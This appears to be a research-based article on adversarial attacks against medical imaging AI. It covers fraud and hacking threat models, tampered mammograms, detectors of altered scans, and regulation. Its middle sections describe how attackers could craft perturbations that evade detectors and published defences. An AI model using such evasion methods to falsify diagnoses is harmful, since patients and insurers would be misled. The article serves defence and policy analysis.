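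Criminals do get into hospital networks. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American health care organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. A fraudulent clinic doesn't need to break in, because it takes the photographs and submits them itself.

An attacker who alters the file also avoids the difficulties that made the first guacamole cat fail, since nobody prints the scan or photographs it from a new angle. The software may still shrink or compress the scan before classifying it, but an attacker who knows about that step can account for it when calculating the changes. The attacker also needs the model or a good surrogate. Levy and colleagues point out that the classifier is usually part of a commercial product, which an attacker could buy and take apart.

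### Why not just swap the scan?

Anyone who can perturb a scan could also replace it with another patient's or change the written diagnosis. Neither requires any knowledge of neural networks, so perturbing the scan can seem needlessly complicated.

Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for the same body under another name. Either check would make it risky to repeatedly swap in another patient's image, but a perturbed image would pass both because it shows the right patient.

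This reply is convincing for insurance fraud, where the same clinic has to get past the same checks many times. It is weaker for a hacker who wants to do harm once, and it doesn't cover a falsified report. But a perturbation has another advantage over falsifying the report, because if an auditor later finds that a mole the classifier called malignant is harmless, the case looks like a genuine software error.

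Image generators are now a third way to alter a medical image. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained generators to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it while keeping the rest of the image plausible. The alterations changed a diagnostic model's answer on 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly. Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding it worked on 209 of 319.

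These aren't adversarial examples in the narrow sense. If someone alters a mammogram to show a tumor, a model that reports cancer has correctly classified a false image. This kind of alteration may be more useful to a fraudster because it can mislead the doctor as well as the software.

### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a small adversarial perturbation against a working clinical system. The *Science* article reported none in 2019. In September 2026, Healthcare in Europe quoted Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, as saying that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. Chen was talking about cyberattacks of every kind and added that they had increased exponentially since 2000, so the lack of published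 cases is weak evidence of how many there have been.

AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), published on its website, claims that an intruder attacked chest X-ray software at a hospital trust in the east of England by adding one universal perturbation to 340–400 images over six weeks. The report doesn't name the trust or the software vendor, and it cites no public document that readers could check. Its details are also hard to reconcile. The perturbation was supposedly designed to produce confident "healthy" answers, yet the vendor reportedly noticed it because too many scores fell in the middle of the range. Without confirmation from the trust or a regulator, this shouldn't count as a documented attack.

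A successful attack might also go unnoticed, because the image looks normal, the software gives an ordinary answer, and a wrong diagnosis has many explanations more common than tampering. Finlayson and colleagues expect a careful fraudster to choose borderline images, on which specialists already disagree.

### Detectors that worked almost perfectly

A hospital could try to catch altered images with a second program that examines how the classifier responds to each one. Ma and colleagues tested four such detectors on their retina, chest X-ray and skin classifiers. They trained each detector on clean and adversarial images, then tested it on a separate set.

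The kernel density detector measures how close the classifier's internal numbers for an image, z, are to those for training images of the class it was assigned:

K(x) = average over x′ of exp( −‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ² )

Here x′ runs over the training images of that class, and σ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance. A low result from the formula means the image is unlike anything the classifier has seen in that class. The deep-feature detector, which is simpler, feeds the numbers from a late layer into a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Another detector uses a coarsened version of those numbers, and the last estimates the local dimension around the image from distances to its neighbours.

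The table gives each detector's AUROC, which here is the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. The ranges cover four attacks.

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Coarsened features | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Local dimension | 0.94–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |

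The kernel density and deep-feature detectors scored above 0.98 in every test. On photographs of everyday objects, comparable detectors often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks, according to Ma and colleagues.

Ma and colleagues also report that a detector trained on one attack recognised the other three with a perfect AUROC of 1.00 each time. This test was easier than the score suggests because they trained and tested the detector on attacks against the same images, so its training data already included the clean versions. The main results don't have this problem, although the skin test used only 107 images.

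Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if attacks are rare. Levy and colleagues set one medical detector to flag 5% of clean scans. At that rate, a hospital that takes 1,000 scans a day would have to investigate about 50 clean ones daily. If one scan a day were altered, at most one alarm in 51 would be real.

### Why medical attacks stand out

Ma and colleagues attribute the detectors' success to the simpler patterns that medical images produce inside the network, which often cover only a small region. A perturbation disturbs a wide area, so it stands out more against a simple pattern than a busy one. They also mapped which parts of each image most affected the answer. In a picture of a cat, the attack moved the most influential region from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, it moved that region from the diseased spot to areas irrelevant to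 the diagnosis.

*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) gives a more mechanical reason: attacks on medical images push the network's internal numbers in a consistent direction until they are far from those of any clean image. The arithmetic of a two-class network suggests why. Its last layer computes the log-odds of disease as

s = v·h + b

where h is the list of numbers from the layer before, v is the "diseased" weights minus the "healthy" weights, and b is a constant. The slope of s with respect to h is v, whatever the image. An attack that turns healthy scans into diseased ones therefore pushes every scan's h in the same direction, and keeps pushing after the label has changed. With a thousand classes, the direction depends on which two classes are involved, so the altered images should be more scattered.

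This also fits one of Ma and colleagues' results. Every detector whose scores varied noticeably did worst on the single-step attack, which was also the weakest attack and so probably moved h the least.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The same explanation shows how an attacker could avoid detection. Suppose clean diseased scans have log-odds between 2 and 6, and an ordinary attack pushes a healthy scan to 20. A detector that flags anything above 8 will catch it. An attacker who knows this can stop at 4, where the classifier still labels the scan "diseased" and the score is within the range for clean diseased scans.

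Real detectors examine many of the classifier's internal numbers at once, but an attacker can include them all when calculating the perturbation. "Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding" adds a term to ordinary white-box attacks to keep these numbers close to those of clean images. The resulting images got past leading medical detectors, and the perturbations stayed too small for people to recognise.

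Levy and colleagues attacked five published medical defences in this way. One detector, which they call MGM, resembles those of Ma and colleagues. It fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the last hidden layer's outputs for clean scans and flags any image whose output is too far from that distribution. The detector's full formula made the attack numerically unstable, so Levy and colleagues replaced it with the squared distance between the layer's output and the distribution's center, ‖h − μ‖². They then looked for perturbations that changed the diagnosis while keeping that distance small. Images made with this simpler formula also fooled the original detector.

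Levy and colleagues overcame the other defences in similar ways. One defence averaged the answers of several networks, so they computed a single sign step for each network and averaged the steps. Another cleaned up noise inside the network. Its designers had claimed protection only against attackers who didn't have the network's weights, so Levy and colleagues trained surrogate networks of the same design and attacked those. The table shows accuracy on the classification tasks.

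| Defence and images | No attack | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM detector, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Several networks, CT scans | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise removal, chest X-rays | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Modified layers, chest X-rays | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% |
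| Detector and adversarial training, chest X-rays | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Detector and adversarial training, retinal scans | 99.0% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

Accuracy under the original attack was a poor guide to protection. MGM and the group of networks had the highest accuracy under that attack, then failed almost completely. Two rows test the published defences less exactly, because Levy and colleagues had to substitute other network designs for the group of networks and the modified layers. They also didn't test Ma and colleagues' own detectors, but those rely on the same kind of evidence, and the AUROC of 0.98 came from attacks that weren't designed to evade detection.

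Ma and colleagues themselves expected that attacks focused on the diseased area might be harder to detect. LatAtk, from Li and colleagues, is one such attack, but it is also designed to shift which features the network relies on, so a detector that uses the network's internal features might still flag it.

### What each protection stops

Levy and colleagues mostly consider outsiders who break into a hospital. The *Science* article focuses more on people who handle the images legitimately. A protection that works well against one group can be useless against the other.

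| Protection | Hacker alters a stored scan | Clinic alters its own image | Someone puts a patch on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | makes access harder | no help | no help |
| Signature made inside the scanner | reveals the change | reveals it if the clinic can't use the key | no help |
| Human review | catches clear cases | misses borderline cases | may reveal a visible patch |
| Detector | catches careless attackers | catches careless attackers | depends on its training |
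| Adversarial training | resists small changes | resists small changes | not designed for this |

The *Science* article recommends storing a hash of each image at the moment of capture. A hash is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing a single pixel by one step gives a completely different code. Comparing hashes can therefore reveal a perturbation too small for people to see. But an intruder who can alter the image may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it.

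A digital signature can reveal whether a scan was altered after it was signed. The scanner computes a hash, a short code derived from the image data, and encrypts it with a private key that only the scanner holds. Any workstation can then check the signature with the matching public key. Levy and colleagues note that DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, already has a field for signatures and that some scanners can create them. They recommend that hospitals turn on signing and have the software check the signature before each analysis.

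Signing protects an image only after the camera captures it. Finlayson and colleagues describe an eye doctor who fixes an adversarial patch to the camera lens, so the camera would sign an already altered image. Legitimate changes, such as compression, also break a signature, so each program that makes them would have to sign the new version. Hospitals are slow to adopt new systems like this. As late as 2013, most still used diagnostic codes published in 1978, and Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing them would cost a major health center up to $20 million.

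A radiologist who reads the scan independently should notice that the software is wrong, because a faint perturbation leaves the visible signs of disease unchanged. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues consider such attacks fairly easy for an expert to catch. This check works only if the case is clear and the radiologist doesn't defer to the software. Reviewing every scan also requires much of the labor that the software was meant to save.

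People do much worse with images that have new content. Five breast-imaging specialists spotted between 29% and 71% of Zhou and colleagues' altered mammograms. After the researchers showed them 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side, two of the five became worse at recognising real images. *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, in The Straits Times, describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them entirely artificial. Without a warning, only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some were fake. Once they knew, they told real from fake 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing a wholly artificial X-ray with the patient's earlier scans should at least expose it.

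**Training the classifier against attacks**

Adversarial training is the only protection in the table that makes the classifier itself harder to fool, but it can also make it less accurate on patients' unaltered images, as it did on Mouton and colleagues' tissue slides.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a share q of images is under attack, the ordinary network gets all of those wrong, and the robust network gets a share R of them right. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if

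q · R > 0.125 · (1 − q)

where 0.125 is the accuracy lost on clean slides. With R between 0.57 and 0.74, the range for their medical networks, q has to exceed about 14% to 18%. No hospital is likely to see attacks on one slide in seven. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a deliberate false diagnosis may do more harm than an accidental one. The robust network was also better on blurred and noisy slides, which are much more common than attacks. Still, with a loss of accuracy this large, protection against attackers is a poor reason by itself to use adversarial training on these slides, and signing the images costs no accuracy at all.

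### What the rules require

The *Science* article suggests small steps, such as adding image hashes to the standards that American clinical laboratories already have to meet. It doesn't recommend keeping vulnerable classifiers out of clinics until they are robust, because that could deny patients useful tools for years. Early rules could also commit hospitals to defences against the wrong threat.

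American law sets general security requirements for medical devices. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of internet-capable devices to plan for security flaws found after sale, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and list its software components. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on device cybersecurity recommends that devices verify that incoming data hasn't changed in transit or storage, which would cover a perturbed scan. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also lists "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to fool a model, among the threats that manufacturers should consider. Neither document is binding or sets a minimum robust accuracy.

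Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget or a test such as AutoAttack, so a manufacturer could try to comply through signed images, a detector or a more robust model. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. The text adopted in 2024 applies Article 15 to such devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2, 2028, so the date in the current version of the Act may differ.
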